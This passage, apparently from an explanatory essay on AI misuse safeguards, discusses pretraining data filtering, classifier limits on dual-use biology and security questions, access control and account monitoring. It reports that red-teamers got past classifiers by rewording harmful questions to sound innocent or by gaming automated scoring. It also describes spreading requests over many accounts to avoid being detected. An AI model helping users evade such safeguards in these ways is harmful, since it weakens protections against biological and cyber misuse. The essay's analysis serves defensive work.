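The two studies do not necessarily conflict. They measured different abilities in different kinds of model, and the attackers in the protein study had exactly the kind of data that the developers had removed. Filtering is likely to last longest when the missing data are hard both to obtain and to deduce. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, since few other safeguards survive once anyone can modify the model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have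 sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That justification looks weak for protein models, since the attack cost $80.

Filtering also removes knowledge for everyone. A developer can loosen a model's classifiers for a trusted scientist, but a model that never learned virology can't help a virologist.

### Requests with no fixed harmful core

Harmful content often doesn't differ from harmless content, though all these defences assume that it does. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. People searching for flaws in software may want to fix them or exploit them, which was the difficulty behind the dispute over Fable 5 in June. Dual-use requests like these have no equivalent of a part that the virus can't change.

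A better classifier can't solve this problem by itself. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question, and one of them intends harm. A classifier that receives only the question must treat them all alike, so however well it is trained, it will either block the 999 legitimate users or allow the attacker's request.

Attackers can also deliberately move towards the ambiguous cases. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful testers rarely got an openly harmful request past the classifiers. Many instead reworded the question until it sounded innocent, or obtained very long answers that gained points in the automated scoring. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggested. This is somewhat reassuring, because attackers who have to ask vaguer questions get less specific help. But it may not hold in fields where the dangerous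 question is also an ordinary professional one.

The main reply to this objection is that developers can use information from outside the conversation. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists access control and monitoring among five current kinds of safeguard, alongside data filtering, training after the main stage and evaluations before release. Access control sets what users can do according to who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives approved professionals versions of its models whose safeguards allow more biology. If 900 of the 999 legitimate users in the example had such access, Anthropic could block the question for everyone else with only 99 false positives.

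Vetting favours people at established institutions over students and independent researchers, and an approved user may still misuse the model or lose control of an account. Vetting also protects only what attackers can't get or build elsewhere. Some developers of specialised biological tools withhold details to prevent misuse, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on restricting access to the original tool.

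Monitoring lets a developer judge a request alongside the account's other activity. A series of ambiguous requests can reveal much more than a single one. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as legitimate researchers to send each of a user's requests. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about 0.2%. After ten, if each is independent evidence, the odds have doubled ten times and the chance is about 50%. The developer could then reasonably restrict the account or have a person review it, while still answering the many researchers who send only one or two such requests.

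Requests from one person are rarely independent evidence, since a vaccine researcher may have good reasons to ask many worrying questions. By the tenth request, the model has already answered the first nine. An attacker who spreads ten requests over ten accounts leaves the developer with only one piece of evidence per account, unless the developer can link the accounts.
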